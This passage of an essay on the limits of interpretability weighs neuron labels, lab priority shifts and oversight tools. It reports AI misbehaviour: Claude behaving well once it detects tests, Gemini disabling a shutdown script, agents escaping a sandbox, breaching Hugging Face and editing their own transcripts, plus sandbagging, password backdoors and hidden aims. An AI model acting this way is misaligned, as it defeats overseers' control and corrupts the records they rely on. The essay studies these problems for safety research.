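The finding that most neurons are easy to describe on ordinary text still stands, and it is a real change from 2023, but this objection limits what follows from it. The exceptions may be in text that nobody tried, as with a model that writes flawed code only when it sees a password. Goodfire also has a commercial interest in the answer. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI has held talks with the company about an acquisition or partnership. Shone and Dunlap's similar conclusion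 is more reassuring for that reason, though Anthropic sells AI models and is not neutral either.

### Why two teams stopped aiming for everything

While neurons were starting to look simpler, two of the largest teams in the field gave up complete understanding as their main goal. Google DeepMind's team announced the change in December 2025. It now picks a specific problem, tries the simplest method first, and judges the work by whether it solves the problem. One of the team's examples is a test Anthropic ran on its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model had stopped misbehaving in safety tests, apparently because it detected that they were tests. When researchers subtracted a pattern of activity connected with being tested, it misbehaved about 8% of the time. They had found the pattern by comparing a single pair of prompts, while knowing very little about how the rest of the model worked.

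Google DeepMind says it made the change partly because it sees a real chance of AI as capable as people within two to five years and wants its research to be useful by then. It also cites disappointing progress. Besides the error in sparse autoencoders, the team mentions "self-repair", in which other parts of a network take over when researchers switch one part off. This makes it hard to learn what a part does by removing it. Models also now work through long chains of reasoning and use outside tools, so explaining a single calculation accounts for less and less of what they do.

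Anthropic's team followed a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team had long aimed at "fully understanding the mechanisms" of neural networks but now concentrates on work that could help with safety within about 18 months. Most of Lindsey's reasons concern present needs. AI systems have attacked real computers and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and people want to know why. Newer models also do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so their written output is becoming a less reliable way to check on them. Lindsey adds that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while turning the model's activity into text, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues do, has gone better.

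Neither team claims to have reached a limit. Google DeepMind says it cannot rule out that complete reverse engineering would work with more time and money, and it wants some researchers to keep trying. Urgency was not its only reason for changing course. If it had been, the decisions would be no evidence about whether people can understand networks, because a team that expected to have fifty years might choose differently. Google DeepMind also objects to the time and effort this work can take. It found it too easy to work for months without learning whether it was making progress, and says it would therefore want quick feedback even if very capable AI were twenty years away.

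The team's overall impression is that networks have some clear structure, which accounts for the main features of their behaviour, and a long tail of "increasingly messy and arcane heuristics" that also affect performance. Researchers have made progress on the clear structure but very little on the heuristics. A larger autoencoder picks up concepts that a smaller one left in its error, and there is no obvious point at which this would stop. If the impression is right, each further improvement in an explanation will take more work and explain less. This would be a soft but possibly more permanent limit. It would come from the networks, so it would slow down any researcher, human or not.

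Another interpretation, based on Cammarata's findings, is that much of the disappointment comes from the tools. Researchers who study a network through an autoencoder inherit the autoencoder's errors, which they can avoid by studying the network's own neurons. Google DeepMind's team could not have considered these findings, because it made its decision ten months before Cammarata's essay appeared. Lindsey's team could have, because it announced its change about two months after the essay and ten days after Shone and Dunlap published their study at the same company. Evidently it did not think that legible neurons had made a complete account easy to achieve.

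### A label for every neuron

Suppose Cammarata is right, and someone writes a one-line label for every neuron in a large language model with a trillion parameters. If the model's lists of activations are about 7,000 numbers long, each neuron has about 21,000 parameters of its own, three for every number on the list. If almost all the parameters belong to neurons, the model has nearly 48 million neurons. With ten words for each neuron's two poles, or twenty words per neuron, the labels would total about 950 million words.

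One person reading for eight hours a day would finish in about 22 years, and a hundred people could divide the list among themselves and finish in under three months. The parameters themselves would take one person some 150 lifetimes. By this measure, a list of labels is a huge improvement, about 350 times shorter than the file it describes, and its length would not put it beyond an organised group of people. (People would not write it, of course. AI agents wrote the descriptions that Tigges and colleagues tested, and an AI model graded them.)

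Even so, the readers could not yet say how the model works. A label usually records what makes a neuron fire, which can be a poor guide to what the neuron does. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two features that both appear to stand for "green" and are both active when the model Claude answers a question about the colour of grass. Suppressing one changes the answer from green to red, but suppressing the other does not change the answer. The second feature matters for a different question, about the code that web pages use for green.

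The researchers then tested whether labels are enough to tell such features apart. They collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features, only one of which affected the answer to a given prompt, and asked Claude to rank them. On a scale where 0 is perfect and guessing would average 0.5, Claude scored 0.457, barely better than guessing, when it saw the text that most strongly activated each feature, which is the usual basis for labels. Adding information about each feature's connections, namely the words it promotes and the later features it acts on, improved the score only somewhat, to 0.355.

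The connections far outnumber the neurons. The small model Qwen3-8B has 442,368 neurons in 36 layers, according to the *Neuron Persona Library*, a website that records what happens when someone raises or lowers each neuron's activity. That makes about 95 billion pairs in which one neuron could affect another in a later layer. Most of these effects are probably negligible, but nobody can tell from the labels which ones matter. A list of these pairs would also leave out the model's attention layers, which carry information from earlier words to later ones and have no neurons of this kind.

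By inneratom-ai's measure, the largest Gemma 3 model needs about 286,000 neurons to produce one token nearly as well as usual. Reading their labels at one second each would take almost 80 hours, or two working weeks. The reader would then have to work out how the neurons combine, which would be possible only if the neurons form groups that can serve as chunks, as "well risen" did for the baker.

Researchers who search for circuits are looking for such groups, but they have no agreed way to tell where one circuit ends and the next begins. In *Slouching Towards Interpretability*, CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026) first treated this as a detail to fill in later, then came to regard it as the main problem. A model's neurons are already separate units that anyone can count, but researchers have to decide what a circuit is before they can count its circuits.

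Labels for individual neurons can leave out how a network works. In the network that adds, 433 of the 512 neurons closely follow one of the five clock faces, so most would be easy to label. Each label would give the frequency of the wave in which the neuron rises and falls, such as 42 or 14. A reader could learn hundreds of these labels without realising that the network adds by turning a pointer. Knowing about the pointer makes the labels mostly unnecessary. In a language model, a few hundred ideas like the pointer might account for most of the 48 million neurons, or it might take millions. Nobody yet has enough of these ideas to estimate the number.

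## Which aims of interpretability depend on human understanding

Researchers use "interpretability" both for understanding a whole language model and for explaining a single action, such as why it deleted the wrong file. Understanding the whole model requires knowing whether it uses a few hundred ideas or millions, but explaining one action may not. Whether interpretability is achievable therefore depends on the aim. The table lists five aims, roughly from the most demanding to the least.

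| Aim | What would defeat it | What would not |
|---|---|---|
| One person understands the whole model | More separate ideas in the model than anyone can learn in a lifetime | Slow, expensive research, if the finished explanation is short |
| A research community understands it between its members | Parts that interact too strongly for specialists to study separately; an important concept that no human can form | The memory and lifespan of any one person |
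| People rule out a given kind of hidden aim | An unexplained remainder big enough to hold such an aim | Complexity that has no bearing on the aim, such as a long store of birthdays |
| People explain one incident afterwards | A cause spread over so many interacting parts that no summary of it predicts anything; missing records | Ignorance of most of the model |
| A tool gives a reliable warning that nobody can fully explain | Dangerous cases unlike any on which people tested the tool | Human limits of memory or concepts |

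Neel Nanda, who worked out how the small network adds, once hoped for a deep and reliable understanding of what AI systems are thinking. According to Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him in 2025, Nanda now thinks this probably won't happen. One person could understand a large model only if a modest number of ideas, like the turning pointer, could replace millions of neuron labels.

A community can divide the work of understanding a model if the model has parts that can be understood separately. More specialists would not help if its parts were inseparable, like the baker's six conditions. If the model used a concept that no human can form, the community could not fully explain the model, but specialists could still locate the concept and describe its inputs and outputs.

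The aims are only roughly ordered. A community that understood 99% of a model would have done something remarkable, but it might still be unable to rule anything out.

### Explaining one incident

Google DeepMind describes a case in which a very simple explanation was enough to account for a model's behaviour. Researchers gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a series of maths problems and told it that the computer would shut down before it had finished them. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when the instructions plainly asked it to allow the shutdown. Its written reasoning suggested that it was confused because it could not both finish the problems and accept the shutdown, although its behaviour looked like self-preservation. When the researchers added that the shutdown took absolute precedence, the model always complied.

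That explanation covers almost nothing about how Gemini works, yet it correctly predicted the effect of changing the instructions. It also did better than the explanation that Gemini was intent on preserving itself, which implied that the model would keep resisting after the change. Méloux and colleagues recommend this kind of test for interpretability in general. They want researchers to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate, state how uncertain it is, and compare it with explicit alternatives.

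A larger incident was harder to explain. In July 2026, AI agents working on a cybersecurity benchmark at OpenAI escaped from their restricted environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) reports that the outside investigators, from the research groups METR and Redwood Research, had the agents' message board and about 1,300 transcripts of their written reasoning. *Behind the Curtain* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes one agent as writing, "External infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it."

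This explains fairly well why that agent carried on. But the agents had looked for ways to edit their own transcripts, and METR found successful tampering, all of it minor, in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. METR also could not check the transcripts against the main model, because it had no access to the model, and OpenAI said its own researchers had no access either. Henry found no sign in the published reports that anyone had examined the model's internal activity. Missing access and immature tools held the investigators back, so the case is not evidence of a limit on human understanding.

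### Ruling something out

An inspector who says a model has no hidden aim of a certain kind makes a claim about every part of the model. Suppose researchers can explain 99% of a model with a trillion parameters. If the cause of an incident lies in that 99%, the rest hardly matters. But the remaining 1% is 10 billion parameters, more than Qwen3-8B has, and Qwen3-8B can hold a conversation and write code. The inspector therefore can't rule out a hidden aim by arguing that the unexplained part is too small to contain one.

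In *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI*, Nanda argues that tests of a model's internal activity miss things, as tests of its outward behaviour do. When a search finds no deception, he asks, "How do you know you didn't just miss it?" He used to believe that looking inside models was the only dependable way to catch a deceptive one, because a clever AI can say whatever people want to hear but would find it harder to fake its internal activity. He now argues that this reasoning holds behavioural tests to a stricter standard than internal ones.

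Some systems are small enough that people can rule out a behavior by testing every input, without understanding how they work. The network that adds has 12,769 possible inputs, so anyone can try them all. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) has about 10⁹⁴ possible prompts of twenty tokens, which is far too many to test.

Another way is to delete whatever nobody can explain and see whether the model still works. In the network that adds, this made the answers slightly better, so an engineer could keep only the five clock faces and know that no unexplained mechanism remained. In GPT-4, keeping only what an autoencoder captured at one layer set the model back as far as losing nine tenths of its training computation, and no company would sell a model in that state. The loss in performance is a fair measure of how far researchers are from ruling anything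 out, though even after the deletion, one of the remaining features might have a use that its label leaves out.

People can also settle for lowering the estimated chance that a model has a hidden aim. *The Urgency of Interpretability* (Amodei) describes an experiment in which one team at Anthropic planted a fault in a model and several other teams found it, some with the help of interpretability tools. Suppose auditors find nine in ten planted aims, never raise a false alarm, and think a new model has a 10% chance of having a hidden aim. Finding nothing would lower that chance to about 1%. But the aims that training produces by accident may be harder to find than planted ones. If the auditors would catch only one in ten of those, finding nothing lowers the chance only to about 9%, which is a very small improvement. Nobody knows the true rate, because nobody can count the aims that auditors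 missed. Nanda is optimistic about using interpretability to show that a model is misaligned, but thinks that "failure to do so tells us little" (quoted in Henry 2026, *Whatever the Odds*).

People also have to specify what they are ruling out. Williams and colleagues suggest that philosophers could help with questions such as what deception is and whether language models have the mental states it requires. If a model had an aim that involved a concept people lack, that aim would be even harder to search for by name. But people can define a harm without knowing the motive behind it. For example, "the model copies its own parameters to an outside computer" is clear enough to search for, whatever the motive.

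### Warnings without explanations

A misuse detector can be useful to people who don't understand how it works. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which a short instruction, added after each of Claude's replies, prompts the model to state whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves and how urgently a person should review the conversation. On Claude Fable 5, this method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, while wrongly flagging 1% of the others.

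Suppose one conversation in a thousand is harmful. Out of a million, the method would flag 780 of the 1,000 harmful ones and about 10,000 harmless ones, so only about 7% of its warnings would be right. That is good enough for choosing which conversations to examine more closely, and Anthropic uses the method as one layer among several. We can work out these figures without knowing how Claude recognises a harmful request.

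However, the figures depend on the cases people tried. They measure agreement with another classifier, so they leave out harmful conversations that both missed, although Zhang and colleagues report that the method has since revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had not. The method is also better suited to catching bad users than a bad model, since a model with a hidden aim would be assessing itself. A warning tool could fail on unusual cases, as GraphCast did on record-breaking weather, and someone who understood how the tool worked would be more likely to foresee the failure. So people can use a warning without understanding it, but they may need some understanding to know when to stop relying on it.

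### Explanations that nobody reads

The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that Paul Christiano runs, wants explanations of neural networks that a program can use, even if no person can follow them. Each would be a formal account of how a network's parameters produce some behaviour, and a program would use it to estimate how often that behaviour occurs. A proof could also serve this purpose, but proofs about large networks seem infeasible. The centre's "heuristic" explanations can therefore assume that two quantities are unrelated until something in the network shows otherwise, so later findings can overturn them.

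Suppose a network writes flawed code only when three internal conditions all hold at once, and each holds on one prompt in a thousand. If the conditions are independent, the flaw appears on one prompt in a billion. Engineers who tried a million random prompts would have a 99.9% chance of seeing nothing wrong, but a program could estimate this rate from the network's parameters without an example of the flaw. If the program then found that two of the conditions always occur together, it would raise the estimate to one in a million.

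People can judge such an explanation by how accurate its estimates are, but not by whether it makes sense, because no one needs to read it. For behaviour common enough to measure, the estimate should be at least as accurate as the one engineers would get by running the network on random inputs for the same amount of computing time.

In 2024 Jacob Hilton, a researcher at the centre, described a further test that he called surprise accounting. Suppose a small network answers yes to all of its 1,024 possible inputs. Without an explanation, each yes is as surprising as a coin landing heads, so the total surprise is 1,024 bits. One explanation is that the network's last step adds a constant too large for any input to outweigh. If a random constant would be that large one time in a thousand, its size adds about 10 bits of surprise, but none of the answers is then surprising, so the total falls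 to about 10 bits. Pointing out that most of the parameters in the first layer are positive would instead add a little surprise and remove none. A lower total means a better explanation, and a program can calculate it even if the explanation fills 2 terabytes.

The centre also hopes to use such explanations to detect when a model produces an output in an unusual way. A program would start with an explanation of why the model writes safe code on ordinary prompts, then check whether the same explanation accounts for its output on each new prompt. If a password made the model produce its code through a different mechanism, the program would flag the output, even if nobody knew the password existed.

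The limits of human memory and human concepts would not obstruct this plan, but the difficulty of finding the explanations might, because the results on searching for circuits apply to machines as well as people. The plan also assumes that networks do not do very unlikely things for no reason, and in 2025 the centre's researchers could state a version of this only as a conjecture. Progress has been on a small scale. When the researchers tried to estimate rare outputs of small language models in 2024, a method that searched for suitable inputs did better than one that worked from the models' internal activity. The tiny AlgZoo networks that nobody had interpreted by January 2026 are the centre's own test cases.

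People could rely on such an explanation without having read it, as they could with the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis. But they would still have to understand the question well enough to write it, as they understood the statement of the hypothesis. A program cannot estimate the chance that a model will betray its users until somebody has defined betrayal exactly.

### AI systems as interpreters

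Other researchers want AI systems to study the network and report to people in ordinary language. This would save a great deal of labour. A person who spent ten minutes examining each of a model's 48 million neurons would need about 4,000 working years. The investigators of the Hugging Face breach had so much evidence that they had to "heavily delegate" their analysis to what they called "often-unreliable AI agents" (quoted in VandeHei and Allen).

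AI interpreters have already found things that people wanted to know. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for safety problems using their method of turning a model's activity into text. They found cases where Claude believed it was being tested but did not say so, and confirmed them by other methods. On a benchmark where AI agents must work out what is wrong with a deliberately misaligned model, agents with this tool did better than those without it.

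One objection is that people who could not trust the model now have to trust its interpreter. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* raises this objection to the verbaliser, arguing that it can invent the thoughts people want to monitor and that nobody can trace which part of the activity led to which statement. An interpreter might also mislead people deliberately. The verbaliser starts as a copy of the model it describes, so it may begin with any hidden aim that model has.

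One reply is to make the interpreter's claims checkable. Steinhardt (2026), in *Foundation Models for Oversight*, proposes training an AI assistant on a huge collection of experiments on a single model. Suppose someone asks the assistant whether the model "sandbags", meaning that it deliberately performs below its ability. The assistant turns the question into a short program that gives the model 20 tasks, once with a label announcing a safety test and once without. Another AI model marks the answers out of ten, and the program reports whether the average is more than 1.5 points higher without the label. The assistant has to name a kind of task for which this happens, and a person can check its answer by running the program.

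This is a good reply when the assistant reports a problem. People need to understand the test and trust the models that write the tasks and mark the answers, but they can ignore the assistant's reasoning. The reply is much weaker when the assistant reports that the model doesn't sandbag on any kind of task, because no single run could confirm that. The Pythagorean triples problem has the same asymmetry, since a colouring that works is easy to check but the proof that no colouring goes further is enormous. AI interpreters therefore help more with explaining a model's behaviour than with ruling behaviour out.

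Another reply is to use an interpreter too weak to scheme. In *A Mechanistic Explanation for Why You Should Do Automated Interpretability*, tsogt (2026) argues that weaker models can interpret stronger ones because capable models converge on similar concepts. The evidence for that convergence is mixed. tsogt also describes a party game in which players must convey a secret word using only 33 other words, and they usually succeed when it is "chocolate" or "salt". A weak interpreter might likewise convey a strong model's simpler concepts but lose the unfamiliar ones, which people most need help understanding.

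People can also compare interpreters. Nanda suggests asking many copies of a model the same question, when the copies cannot coordinate, and looking for inconsistencies. Applied to interpreters, this would catch random invention but would be less effective against errors they share because they learned from the same text. Nanda nevertheless thinks that if highly reliable safeguards ever come, they will probably come from AI systems that people trust enough to do the research or the monitoring.

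### What the laboratories say they need

Amodei wrote in 2025 that Anthropic aimed to reach a point by 2027 where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems". He envisioned a check-up, like a brain scan, that would very likely reveal faults such as a tendency to lie or seek power, as well as weaknesses that let users bypass a model's safety training. He strongly expected interpretability to reliably diagnose even very advanced AI within five to ten years, but worried that this might be too late.

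The target is less demanding than it may seem. A scan that detected most problems would be an excellent warning, but others could still go undetected. People could build such a scan without understanding the whole model.

Anthropic had not reached the goal by early December 2026. Its interpretability team now runs monitors that rely on turning activity into text, but does not consider the tools reliable enough to be a main line of defence, according to Lindsey. In September Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's work on stress-testing alignment, wrote that auditing was "starting to get really hard" and that keeping up would take new techniques, perhaps ones that use interpretability. The deadline is less than four weeks away if "by 2027" means before the year begins, and about thirteen months away if it means before the year ends.

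Laboratories have managed without such a scan largely because their models write out their reasoning. OpenAI says its current system for monitoring this reasoning, which was not running at the time, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommended investing in this kind of monitoring but warned that it misses some misbehaviour and that the opportunity to monitor reasoning this way may be fragile.

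Nanda argues that written reasoning is informative because, on tasks near the limit of its ability, a model probably has to write down intermediate steps to get the answer, so the important ones tend to appear on the page. This applies to fewer tasks as models learn to do more without writing. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems with no written reasoning, and that OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The UK AI Security Institute also expects that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could get worse as AI develops. If they do, laboratories will need to read models' internal activity for the same everyday purposes, mostly to get warnings and explain particular incidents.

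### Planning for incomplete explanations

Suzuki and Wang advise planning for incomplete explanations and explaining only the behaviour that matters. The premise of this advice is safe even if one doubts their theorem, because nobody has a complete explanation of a large model.

It is harder to know which behaviour matters. When a mortgage is refused, this is obvious, because the applicant wants the reason for one decision. Amodei notes that the law already requires lenders to explain such decisions, which keeps them from using models they cannot interpret. But when a model has a hidden aim, nobody knows which part of the model matters until someone has found the aim. If a rule accepted incomplete explanations and ignored the remainder, a company could honestly omit the password along with everything else it had not understood. Regulators could instead ask how large the remainder is, for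 example by having companies report how much performance a model loses when they delete what they cannot explain. In 2025, Amodei thought it was too early to require companies to examine the inside of their models, because it was unclear what a law should require. He preferred to make companies disclose how they test their models.

Some researchers think that settling for partial explanations will also harm the science. One commenter on Google DeepMind's change of course argued that nobody can predict what an important discovery will be good for, and asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin pursuing only plans that would prove useful within ten years. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* adds that when researchers judge interpretability by whether it beats simpler methods on some score, the work that survives will be whatever raised the score, whether or not it improved anyone's understanding.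 Another commenter replied that the great majority of progress comes from modest improvements. Google DeepMind concedes that the worry about missing breakthroughs might be right, though it thinks too many researchers already prefer basic science. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* argues that both camps are missing something and proposes a middle way, which is to train AI decoders to read a network's activity.

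The history of chemistry offers some support to each side. Chemists did excellent work for generations without being able to explain affinity, but the explanation came from physicists who were trying to understand the atom.
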